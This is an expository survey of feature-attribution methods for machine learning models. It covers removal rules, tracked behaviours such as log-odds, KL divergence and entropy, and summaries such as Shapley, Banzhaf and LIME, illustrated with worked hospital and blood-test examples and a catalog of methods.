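Suppose the hospital's model gives a patient a 0.9 risk of diabetes. If we hide the blood glucose, the risk falls to 0.5, and if we hide the age instead, it rises to 0.99. The effect of glucose is 0.40 in probability and 2.20 in log-odds. The effect of age is −0.09 in probability and −2.40 in log-odds. Glucose therefore has the larger effect in probability, but age has the larger effect in log-odds. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 is a small step in probability, but it raises the odds from 9:1 to 99:1.

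If both features had pushed the prediction in the same direction, hiding them one at a time would have ranked them the same way on either scale, because the log-odds rise whenever the probability does. Methods that average over several subsets can still rank such features differently on the two scales. Suppose the predicted probability is 0.6 with feature A alone and 0.5 with feature B alone, but adding a third feature raises these to 0.95 and 0.99. Averaged over the two comparisons, A leads by 0.03 in probability, but B leads by 0.62 in log-odds.

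It also matters whether we convert to log-odds before or after averaging over a missing feature. Suppose the predicted probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.99, depending on the missing feature's value. Averaging first gives a probability of 0.745, which has log-odds of 1.07, while converting first gives average log-odds of 2.30. A user who asks for an explanation "in log-odds" therefore has to specify which order the set function should use.

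### Explanations for a single class

When a method tracks the probability of one class, features that support the class get high scores and features that count against it get low ones. Keeping only the highest-scoring features therefore removes most of the evidence against the class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital discharge summary includes the words "denies chest pain". The full summary might imply a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted, but without "denies" the chance might appear to be 80%.

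Jethani and colleagues prove that if a method explains the true label, the features it selects can predict that label better, on average, than the full input can. The extra accuracy must come from the selection, which depended on the true label. Explaining the model's predicted class prevents this on average, because the predicted class depends only on the input. But for some inputs, the selected features can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. They imagine a clinician who has time to read only the highlighted parts of the notes on a patient with a predicted 52% risk of death. Highlights chosen to support that prediction would leave out findings that point toward survival, even if those findings would affect the patient's care.

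Their remedy is a different set function, which compares the probabilities of all the classes with and without the missing features:

$$v_x(S) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\big) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_S)}.$$

*D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. With cross-entropy as the loss, this set function is the same as *w_x(S)* up to a constant, so it tracks the behavior that L2X and REAL-X already tracked. Jethani and colleagues built SHAP-KL from it, and their new step was to combine it with Shapley values.

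In the discharge summary, removing "denies" raises the probability of readmission from 0.55 to 0.80 and lowers the probability of no readmission from 0.45 to 0.20, a divergence of 0.16. If we track the probability of readmission, the word's effect is −0.25, which puts it near the bottom of the ranking. Tracking the divergence instead gives an effect of +0.16 and moves the word toward the top.

The score of −0.25 is correct, since "denies" does make readmission less likely. The leak occurs because the selection keeps the highest scores and discards the most negative ones. Ranking the features by absolute value would keep "denies" without changing the set function, so part of the problem is how people use the scores.

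Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods on heart recordings, retinal images and discharge summaries. They kept a growing share of each method's top-ranked features and measured how well a surrogate model predicted the true label from them. When the methods explained the true label, the features selected by several single-class methods predicted it better than the full input did on all three datasets. Error in the surrogate could account for some of this gain, but the gain was smaller for SHAP-KL, which cannot leak the label on average.

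The advantage was less clear when the single-class methods explained the predicted class, as they must in practice. The fairest comparison is between SHAP-KL and its single-class counterpart, SHAP-S. SHAP-KL did better on the heart recordings (−0.073 against −0.095, where higher is better) and slightly better on the retinal images, but slightly worse on the discharge summaries. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped except on the heart recordings. Jethani and colleagues also prove that the best possible method under the test minimizes this same divergence, so the test favors SHAP-KL in principle.

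They also defend single-class explanations for some purposes. For example, a chemist looking for molecules that stop a bacterium from growing wants to know which parts of a molecule make that outcome more likely, so it makes sense to explain the same class for every molecule.

### Averages and guarantees

Huang, Marques-Silva and Létoffé argue that Shapley scores can mislead people even when they are computed exactly, because SHAP's set function is an average prediction. The argument began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which examines whether a feature irrelevant to a prediction can get a nonzero score, and whether a relevant one can get zero.

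Relevance can be defined logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed from it.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two independent features. The four inputs are equally likely, and the model returns these values:

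| | *x*₂ = 0 | *x*₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| *x*₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1. Fixing *x*₁ at 1 guarantees this prediction, but fixing *x*₂ at 1 does not, so only *x*₁ is relevant. The average prediction is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with *x*₁ fixed, 1.25 with *x*₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. Adding *x*₁ first raises the average by 0.25, and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is zero even though it guarantees the prediction. Adding *x*₂ first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it second has no effect, so the irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of 0.25, which is the entire difference between the prediction and the average.

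Their replacement keeps the Shapley value but changes the set function:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, *v_a* is 1 for every subset that contains *x*₁ and 0 for the others, so *x*₁ scores 1 and *x*₂ scores 0. They prove that, in general, a feature's score under *v_a* is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

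The first such examples came from enumerating small functions, a search that doesn't scale beyond a few features, as *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges. They also involved classifiers whose classes the method treated as numbers. One could therefore object that such examples are rare, or that they depend on treating classes as numbers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) answers both objections by proving that there are arbitrarily many such Boolean classifiers and by giving examples of regression models. Some of these regression models are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The proofs show that the problem is possible in many kinds of models, but not how often it affects models that people use.

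A harder objection is that Shapley scores and logical relevance may measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and replies that it is hard to see what the scores could mean without misleading people. It also quotes an early paper on Shapley explanations, which said that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" would have a contribution of zero.

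That promise is looser than the mathematics, which guarantees a feature a Shapley value of zero only if it adds nothing to any subset. Here, *x*₂ does add something when *x*₁ is unknown. The scores of 0 and 0.25 correctly divide the difference between this prediction and the average prediction (1 − 0.75). They would mislead someone who wanted to know which feature guarantees the prediction, and a user cannot tell from the word "importance" which question the scores answer.

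*The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts *v_a* and attributes the flaws solely to the old set function. That claim is too strong, because changing the summary also fixes the example above. If we keep the average prediction but hide one feature at a time from the full input, *x*₁ scores −0.25 and *x*₂ scores 0, so only the relevant feature gets a nonzero score. But changing the summary does not work for every model. With the model max(*x*₁, *x*₂) and the input (1, 1), either feature alone guarantees the prediction, yet both score 0 because hiding either one leaves the other at 1.

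The new set function also discards information, because it records whether the prediction can change but not by how much. Its scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. For a regression model, the user has to decide how large a change must be to count. If we ignored changes of up to 0.5 in the example, fixing *x*₂ at 1 would also guarantee the prediction, because the only possible outputs would be 1 and 1.5. Both features would then be relevant. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* sets the tolerance at 0.5. Its formula ignores a change of exactly that size, although its worked example counts it.

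Computing *v_a* can also be hard. For some logical circuits, ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time to compute, but computing scores based on *v_a* is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also propose a compromise that tracks the probability that the prediction stays the same. They tested it on six small decision trees that they knew caused problems for SHAP. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the compromise did so for none. The compromise is still an average, so it lacks the guarantee that *v_a* has.

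*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the scores based on *v_a*. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. This makes the check fast, but it can accept a false guarantee. In the earlier example with *f* = *x*₁, fixing *x*₂ at 1 counts as a guarantee unless the sample contains a row with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1.

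They compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings and puts most weight on the top few features. The mean overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which describes the result for the handwritten digits better than the result for the iris flowers. They also call for researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP. The comparison shows that the choice of set function often changes the ranking, but it includes no independent standard for judging which ranking is better.

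The function *v_a* fits the framework of Covert and colleagues only after a small adjustment, which is to replace the model with a function that returns 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. If the average of that function is 1, the prediction is guaranteed. The original model's average prediction *F(x_S)* is not enough to calculate *v_a*, because an average of 1 may come from outputs that are all 1 or from a mixture of 0.5 and 1.5.

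### Tracking uncertainty

A feature can leave the expected prediction unchanged and still affect how uncertain that prediction is. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a label *Y* drawn from a normal distribution with mean *X* and standard deviation *Z*. The best prediction of *Y* is *X*, so a method that tracks the prediction gives *X* all the credit and *Z* none. But a confidence interval depends on *Z*, and is ten times as wide at *Z* = 0.5 as at *Z* = 0.05.

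One proposal is to track the entropy of the label given the available features, *H(Y | x_S)*. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no outcome has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if the answer is certain.

For example, suppose the output of *f* = *x*₁ is the probability that the label is 1. At the input (1, 1), conditional removal gives an entropy of 1 bit with no features, 0 with *x*₁ and 0.47 with *x*₂. The entropies are the same at (0, 0), although *x*₁ raises the prediction at (1, 1) and lowers it at (0, 0). Entropy therefore measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label, but not which label the feature supports.

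Entropy is closely related to the loss averaged over possible labels, which INVASE uses. With a logarithmic loss, INVASE averages over the labels that are likely given all the features, whereas entropy averages over those that are likely given only the features in *S*. Unlike LossSHAP, neither needs the true label. This is useful in online advertising, for instance, where a customer may see an advertisement today and buy a week later. Watson and colleagues' scores can help explain a change in the model's uncertainty before the sales data arrive.

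They also prove that if adding a feature to *S* doesn't change the entropy at any input, the label is independent of that feature given the features in *S*. The same is not true of the ordinary prediction, since *Z* never changes the expected value of *Y* even though *Y* depends on it.

*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) extends this work to predictions with several outcomes. It also notes that each choice of set function answers a different question.

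Running ordinary SHAP on a model's entropy would not give the scores that Watson and colleagues want, because SHAP would average the entropy over the missing features. The model *f* = *x*₁ makes a certain prediction for every complete input, so its entropy and any average of it are 0, and both features would score zero. Averaging the predictions first and then taking the entropy gives 1 bit when both features are missing, and knowing *x*₁ reduces this to 0.

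## The third choice: how the effects are summarized

A set function *u* assigns a number to every subset of the features, which means more than a million numbers for 20 features. These are too many to read, so a method has to reduce them to a score for each feature or to a selected subset. Covert and colleagues found eight rules for doing this.

We can compare the rules on one small game, which is game theory's word for a set function. Suppose the hospital's model raises an alarm if any of three blood tests is positive, so *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃). It also receives the patient's room number as a fourth feature and ignores it. All three tests are positive for this patient, and a removed test counts as negative. The set function is

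$$u(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ contains feature 1, 2 or 3,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Only the empty set and the set {4} have a value of 0.

### Scoring the features

Occlusion and permutation tests remove one feature from the full set:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Hiding one blood test leaves two others to raise the alarm, so every feature scores 0.

The univariate predictors approach, which statisticians use to choose variables, does the reverse and adds one feature to the empty set:

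$$a_i = u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing).$$

Each blood test now scores 1, and the room number scores 0.

RISE takes the mean value of random subsets that include the feature:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[u(S) \mid i \in S\big].$$

In its experiments, each feature had a 50% chance of staying in the subset. Each blood test scores 1, because any subset that contains it has a value of 1. The room number scores 7/8, because seven of the eight subsets that contain it also contain a blood test.

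The Shapley value averages the feature's marginal contributions, which are the changes in *u* when the feature joins a subset:

$$\phi_i(u) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big).$$

This is the same as adding the features in a random order and averaging the change in the output when feature *i* is added. A blood test changes the output only if it is added before the other two, which happens in a third of the orders, so it scores 1/3, while the room number scores 0.

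The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. It gives every subset of the other features the same weight:

$$\psi_i(u) = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \big(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big).$$

A blood test changes the output when it is added to two of the eight possible subsets, the empty set and {4}, so it scores 1/4. The room number again scores 0.

None of the 26 methods uses the Banzhaf value, but RISE comes close. When RISE has a 50% chance of keeping each feature, a feature's score equals the average of *u* over all subsets plus half its Banzhaf value. This is 7/8 + 1/8 = 1 for a blood test and 7/8 + 0 = 7/8 for the room number. RISE therefore ranks features in the same order as the Banzhaf value, apart from sampling error, but a feature with no effect doesn't score zero.

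Four of these scores differ only in how they weight subsets of different sizes:

| Features already present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change when a blood test joins | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight under include-one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight under Shapley | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Weight under Banzhaf | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Weight under remove-one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives middle sizes more weight because they contain the most subsets. With 20 features, subsets of 6 to 13 other features get 94% of the Banzhaf weight but only 40% of the Shapley weight.

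LIME uses the remaining scoring rule, which approximates the set function with an additive model:

$$g(S) = b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i.$$

The score of feature *i* is its coefficient *bᵢ*. LIME picks the coefficients that minimize

$$\Omega(b_1, \dots, b_d) + \sum_{S} \pi(S)\,\big[u(S) - g(S)\big]^2.$$

Here *π(S)* is the weight of subset *S*, and Ω is a penalty that often pushes small scores to zero. The scores for the blood tests depend on the weights.

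### Selecting a subset

The other three rules return a set of features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* notes that a selection must avoid redundant features, since otherwise one could report every feature. Each rule therefore limits or penalizes the size of the set.

Six methods look for a small subset that has a high value by itself. They do this in three ways:

- Minimal image representation finds the smallest subset with *u(S)* ≥ *t*, for a threshold *t* that the user picks.
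- L2X and Extremal Perturbations, a method for images, find the subset of a fixed size *k* with the highest value.
- INVASE, REAL-X and FIDO-CA maximize *u(S)* − *λ*|*S*|, where *λ* is the penalty for each selected feature.

With *t* = 1, *k* = 1 or *λ* between 0 and 1, all of these return one of the three blood tests, and it could be any of them. With *k* = 2, every pair of features is equally good, including a blood test paired with the room number.

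Meaningful Perturbations looks for a small subset whose removal leaves a low value:

$$S^* = \underset{S}{\arg\min}\; u(D \setminus S) + \lambda|S|.$$

The method selects all three blood tests if *λ* is below 1/3, because the alarm stops only when all three are removed. If *λ* is above 1/3, the penalty for removing three features is larger than the gain, so the method selects no features.

The Masking Model, another method for images, combines the two aims by partitioning the features:

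$$S^* = \underset{S}{\arg\max}\; u(S) - \gamma\,u(D \setminus S) - \lambda|S|.$$

With *γ* = 1, it selects all three blood tests if *λ* is below 1/2, one of them if *λ* is between 1/2 and 1, and none if *λ* is above 1. The number of "influential" features therefore depends on *λ*, which the user chooses.

Game theory provides a common description of these rules. Suppose each player *i* in a game receives a payment *zᵢ*. The excess of a coalition, or group of players, is what the group can earn without the others minus what its members receive:

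$$e(S, z) = u(S) - \sum_{i \in S} z_i.$$

If every feature receives the same allocation *λ*, the excess is *u(S)* − *λ*|*S*|, which INVASE, REAL-X and FIDO-CA maximize. With *λ* = 0.2, a single blood test has an excess of 0.8, all three tests together have 0.4, and the room number has −0.2. Meaningful Perturbations minimizes the excess of the features it leaves in the input, so it leaves only the room number.

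The rules with a threshold or a fixed size use payments of zero, so the excess is *u(S)*. The Masking Model uses payments of *λ*/(1 + *γ*) and maximizes the excess of the selected features minus *γ* times the excess of the rest. In game theory, a coalition with a high excess has a reason to leave the game. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that features can't do this, so the analogy applies only to the calculation.

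### Redundant causes and Mill's method of difference

Covert and colleagues trace feature removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, one of his five methods for identifying causes. The method compares a case in which an outcome occurs with a case that is the same except for one missing circumstance. If the outcome disappears too, that circumstance was part of the cause. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual.

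In the blood test example, removing any one of the three tests leaves the alarm on, but removing all three turns it off. Someone who removed only one test at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Remove-one scores have this problem because each measures whether a feature is necessary when all the others are present.

One could repeat the comparison with every combination of the other features. The first test then makes a difference in two of the eight comparisons. Mill's rule applies to each comparison, but it doesn't determine how to combine the eight conflicting results into one score. The choice of summary determines that, and therefore also how redundant causes share credit.

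The opposite kind of model causes a different problem. Suppose the alarm sounds only if all three tests are positive:

| Score of each blood test | Any one test is enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 0 | 1 |
| Include one | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same for both models, so they can't show whether the tests are substitutes or whether each is indispensable. The two simpler scores can show this if we use them together. (Some methods score interactions between features separately.)

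### The Shapley axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only score with certain desirable properties, called axioms. Covert and colleagues list five, which are more than the proof of uniqueness requires:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to *u(D)* − *u*(∅).
- **Symmetry:** if two features make the same contribution to every subset, they get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the value of any subset scores 0.
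- **Additivity:** the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of their scores.
- **Marginalism:** if all the marginal contributions are the same in two games, so are the scores.

The names of the axioms vary. Gevaert and Saeys, for example, call the third axiom "null" and use "dummy" for a stronger version, which requires that a feature that always contributes the same amount get exactly that amount.

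The proof of uniqueness starts with simple games in which a coalition wins only if it contains every member of some group *R*. Features outside *R* never matter, so they score 0. The members of *R* are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so each scores 1/|*R*|. Every other game is a weighted sum of these, so linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity, determines its scores.

For the blood tests, the weighted sum adds the games for each single test, subtracts the games for each pair and adds the game for all three. The first test belongs to one single-test game, two pair games and the three-test game, so its score is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3, as before.

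The other scoring rules each break at least one axiom:

| Summary | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Additivity | Marginalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banzhaf value | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Include one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean when included | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Additive model | Depends on weights | Depends on weights and penalty | Depends on weights and penalty | Yes, without a penalty | Yes |

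The blood tests' scores add up to 0 under remove-one, 3 under include-one and 3/4 under Banzhaf, while *u(D)* − *u*(∅) is 1. The Banzhaf total can be much further from 1. With ten redundant tests instead of three, each would have a value of 1/512, for a total of about 0.02.

Gevaert and Saeys use a three-player game to illustrate the problem with the mean when included. Player 1 adds 1 to every coalition it joins, but its mean is 4.25 because its partners contribute too. If player 2 adds 3 more to each of its coalitions, player 1's mean rises to 5.75, although player 1 still adds 1.

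The Banzhaf value replaces efficiency with a property called 2-efficiency: if two features merge into one, the new feature's score is the sum of the old scores. Merging the first two blood tests gives a Banzhaf value of 1/2, which is 1/4 + 1/4. The Shapley value of the merged feature is also 1/2, but the two separate Shapley values add up to 2/3. The property matters for images, where the user decides how many pixels make up a feature. But 2-efficiency applies only to the merged features, and the third test's Banzhaf value still rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

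Selection rules have no scores to add up, but Covert and colleagues identify similar properties for them. For example, if a feature never contributes anything, at least one of the best subsets should leave it out. This isn't always true for rules that select a fixed number of features. With *k* = 4, the only possible selection from the hospital's model includes the room number.

The exact wording of an axiom also matters. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) shows that symmetry, as Lundberg and Lee appear to have worded it, is incompatible with two of their other properties. In the counterexample, two features have interchangeable effects on the model, but one is absent from the input. Missingness gives the absent feature a score of 0, and symmetry requires the other feature to have the same score, but the two scores should add up to 1. The contradiction comes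 from the wording and doesn't affect the Shapley value itself.

### Four scores from one regression

Covert and colleagues show that LIME's additive model can reproduce four of the other scores. With no penalty, only the weights *π(S)* need to change:

| Weights | Resulting scores |
|---|---|
| 1 if at most one feature is missing, otherwise 0 | Remove one |
| 1 if at most one feature is present, otherwise 0 | Include one |
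| 1 for every subset | Banzhaf value |
| (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, \|*S*\|) · \|*S*\| · (*d* − \|*S*\|)] | Shapley value |

C(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of subsets of size |*S*|. The first two results hold because only *d* + 1 subsets have any weight and the additive model has *d* + 1 coefficients, so it can fit the values of *u* on those subsets exactly. Each coefficient must then equal the difference between two values of *u*.

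The Shapley weights are infinite for the empty set and the full set because the formula divides by zero, so the additive model must match *u* exactly on those two sets. This guarantees efficiency. With four features, the weights are 1/4 for subsets of one or three features and 1/8 for subsets of two.

Other weights can break the dummy axiom. Suppose we give equal weight to every subset of at most two features and leave out the larger ones. Each blood test then scores 0.49, and the room number scores 0.15, even though the model doesn't use it. This happens because a subset that contains the room number can include at most one blood test. The additive model can't represent the alarm exactly, and some of its error ends up in the room number's coefficient.

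An explanation from LIME therefore depends on the weights as well as on how features are removed. Two users who run LIME with different weights may compute quite different scores.

### Is the Shapley value the best summary?

Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it divides the whole effect among the features and takes their interactions into account. In the blood test example, by contrast, remove-one gives no credit to any test, the Banzhaf values don't add up to the total, and a selection rule may report one test and omit two that are just as good. But Covert and colleagues say the importance of efficiency may depend on the use. They also cite a study in which people found SHAP's visualizations harder to understand than simpler explanations, so a short list of features may sometimes be more useful.

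One objection concerns additivity. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a rule that divides the total equally among features that have any effect. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy but violates additivity, and it is useless for linear models. For 10*x*₁ + *x*₂, with independent features that average zero, the rule gives each feature 5.5 at the input (1, 1), whereas their Shapley values are 10 and 1.

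However, the Shapley value can also become an equal split when the model isn't additive. For a product of *d* independent features that average zero, every feature scores *f(x)*/*d*. For the input (1, 2, 5), the product is 10 and each feature scores 10/3. Equal scores are reasonable for measuring the effect of a missing feature, because removing any one reduces the average prediction to zero. They don't help someone decide which value to change, since adding 1 to the first feature doubles the product, while adding 1 to the third raises it by a fifth.

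*Feature Importance* (2023) questions why axioms designed for paying players in a game should apply to statistical models. It isn't clear why a feature's importance should depend on its contribution to every smaller set of features, or why importance should add up when features interact. The paper also asks, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" Efficiency gives a partial answer when *u* is a prediction, because the scores then add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, but it doesn't explain what any single score means.

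*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) disputes an early claim that the axioms make the scores reflect every effect a feature has. A feature's effects can cancel, as the contributions of 0.25 and −0.25 did in Létoffé and colleagues' example.

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, object to the equal weight that the Shapley value gives to subsets of every size. Some sizes may be more informative than others, so they let the weights vary:

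$$\phi_w(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,\Delta_j(x_i).$$

Here Δ*ⱼ* is the feature's average contribution when *j* − 1 other features are already present, and the weights add up to 1. Such a score, called a semivalue, satisfies all the Shapley axioms except efficiency. Kwon and Zou consider efficiency inessential because multiplying every score by the same constant violates it without changing the ranking. But efficiency also determines the weights, and changing the weights can change the ranking.

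They choose the weights using a test of how quickly the top-ranked features recover the prediction. The test reveals the features in order of their absolute scores and adds up the remaining errors, so a lower total is better. In one of their settings, the model is 1.5*x*₁ + *x*₂, and the features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. For the input (1, −1.6), we calculate a prediction of −0.1. Under conditional removal, *x*₁ alone gives 2.1 and *x*₂ alone gives −3.04, so *x*₁ comes closer to the prediction. But the Shapley values are 2.52 for *x*₁ and −2.62 for *x*₂, so ranking by absolute score puts *x*₂ first.

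With two features, this test always agrees with remove-one, because the error after revealing *x*₁ is the effect of removing *x*₂. The example shows that the Shapley value can fail the test, but it doesn't show that the test is the right standard.

In a simulation with 100 correlated features, the total error was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for remove-one and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. Part of this advantage is guaranteed because WeightedSHAP tries about a dozen sets of weights, including the Shapley weights, and keeps whichever does best on the test. It therefore can't do worse than the Shapley value if the same estimates are used for both.

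The results on real data are somewhat more independent, because they also measure error against the true answers. On an airfoil noise dataset, which Kwon and Zou expanded from 5 features to 15, WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with its top 10 features, and the Shapley ranking never achieved an error that low. However, this test also reveals the top-ranked features first, so it resembles the test Kwon and Zou used to choose the weights. They chose new weights for a test that removes the top features first, and they acknowledge that no single method does best on both.

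WeightedSHAP also chooses weights separately for each input. Two patients' scores may therefore be hard to compare because they use different weights. Axioms that hold for fixed weights may not hold for the complete procedure. Additivity, for example, can fail because the best weights for the sum of two games may differ from the best weights for each game.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. In the blood test example, a user who wants to divide the alarm among its causes needs efficiency, which the Shapley value provides. To decide whether the hospital can skip one of the tests, the user needs the remove-one score, which is correctly 0.

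### What each summary costs

The summaries also differ in how many values of *u* they need:

| Summary | Values of *u* for an exact result | With 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one or include one | *d* + 1 | 21 |
| Best subset of size *k* | C(*d*, *k*) | 15,504 for *k* = 5 |
| Mean when included, Shapley, Banzhaf or a general additive model | About 2*ᵈ* | About 1 million |
| Other selection rules | Up to 2*ᵈ* | About 1 million |

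Each value can require many runs of the model. For example, even remove-one takes about 2,000 runs for 20 features when using marginal removal with 100 replacement rows.

Most methods therefore use approximations. IME, SAGE and RISE sample subsets or orders at random. With 100 random orders, the standard error of a blood test's Shapley value is about 0.05. Adding irrelevant features wouldn't change the error, although each order would take longer to evaluate. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP based on the regression above, fit the additive model to a sample of subsets. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate Shapley values in polynomial time.

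Selection methods need different shortcuts. Several replace the yes-or-no choice for each feature with a number between 0 and 1, which makes the search easier. Minimal image representation removes features step by step as long as the prediction holds. In the blood test example, it keeps whichever test it considers last. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and the Masking Model train a second model to make the selection in a single run, and CXPlain trains one to produce scores in the same way.

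WeightedSHAP takes little more time to compute than the Shapley value because both are calculated from the same marginal contributions. On a dataset of fraudulent transactions, estimating the contributions took 20.7 seconds per input, and choosing the weights took another 0.18 seconds.

Some shortcuts for calculating Shapley values do not satisfy the axioms. *llmSHAP* (2025), which explains the outputs of language models, examines a method that calculates Shapley values within short windows of neighboring features and averages the results. In an example with four features and a total value of 2, the scores are 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which add up to 5/4. The first and third features are interchangeable in the full game, but the first scores twice as much because they appear in different windows.

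## Which methods fit the three choices, and which do not

A removal rule, a tracked behavior and a summary are enough to describe most of the methods mentioned so far. The table below lists the choices that Covert and colleagues assigned to each method in their catalog.

The conditional permutation test replaces a feature's value with one that fits the values of the other features, instead of shuffling the whole column. Feature ablation, also called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), retrains the model without each feature in turn. SPVIM extends Shapley Net Effects from linear models to any model.

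| Method | Feature removal | Model behavior | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IME (2009) | Separate models | Prediction | Shapley value |
| IME (2010) | Uniform | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Product of marginals | Prediction | Shapley value |
| SHAP | Conditional or marginal | Prediction | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal | Prediction | Shapley value |
| TreeSHAP | Averaging inside the tree | Prediction | Shapley value |
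| LossSHAP | Conditional | Loss on one example | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Conditional | Loss over the dataset | Shapley value |
| Shapley Net Effects, SPVIM | Separate models | Loss over the dataset | Shapley value |
| Shapley Effects | Conditional | Loss against the model's own output, over the dataset | Shapley value |
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Remove one |
| Prediction Difference Analysis (PredDiff) | Conditional | Prediction | Remove one |
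| CXPlain | Zeros | Loss on one example | Remove one |
| Permutation test | Marginal | Loss over the dataset | Remove one |
| Conditional permutation test | Conditional | Loss over the dataset | Remove one |
| Feature ablation | Separate models | Loss over the dataset | Remove one |
| Univariate predictors | Separate models | Loss over the dataset | Include one |
| LIME for images | User's baseline | Prediction | Additive model |
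| LIME for tables | Draw a different value | Prediction | Additive model |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Mean when included |
| L2X, REAL-X | Surrogate model | Loss against the model's own output | High-value subset |
| INVASE | Training with missing features | Loss averaged over possible labels | High-value subset |
| Minimal image representation | Extended pixels | Prediction | High-value subset |
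| Extremal Perturbations | Blur | Prediction | High-value subset |
| FIDO-CA | Generated content | Prediction | High-value subset |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blur | Prediction | Low-value subset |
| Masking Model | User's baseline | Prediction | Partition |

The table has 29 names rather than 26 because Covert and colleagues left minor variations out of their count. One way to reach 26 is to treat the two versions of IME as one method, do the same for LIME, and count KernelSHAP as a form of SHAP.

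More than half of the methods in the table track the prediction for a single input, and 11 use the Shapley value. None selects a subset of features by its loss over the whole dataset. That would amount to finding the *k* features that best predict the outcome across a dataset, which is ordinary feature selection, and statisticians don't usually regard it as a way to explain a model.

### Changing one choice at a time

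Many of these methods differ in only one choice. The next table compares them for the model *f* = *x*₁ and the input (1, 1), with each method differing from the one above it in a single choice. As before, the two features agree 90% of the time, the label matches *x*₁ in 80% of cases, and the loss is squared error.

| Method | What changes | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (start) | 1 | 0 |
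| PredDiff | Removal: zeros to conditional | 0.1 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation test | Behavior: prediction to loss over the dataset | 0.018 | 0 |
| SAGE | Summary: remove one to Shapley value | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| LossSHAP, if the label is 1 | Behavior: dataset to one example | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SHAP, with conditional removal | Behavior: loss to prediction | 0.3 | 0.2 |

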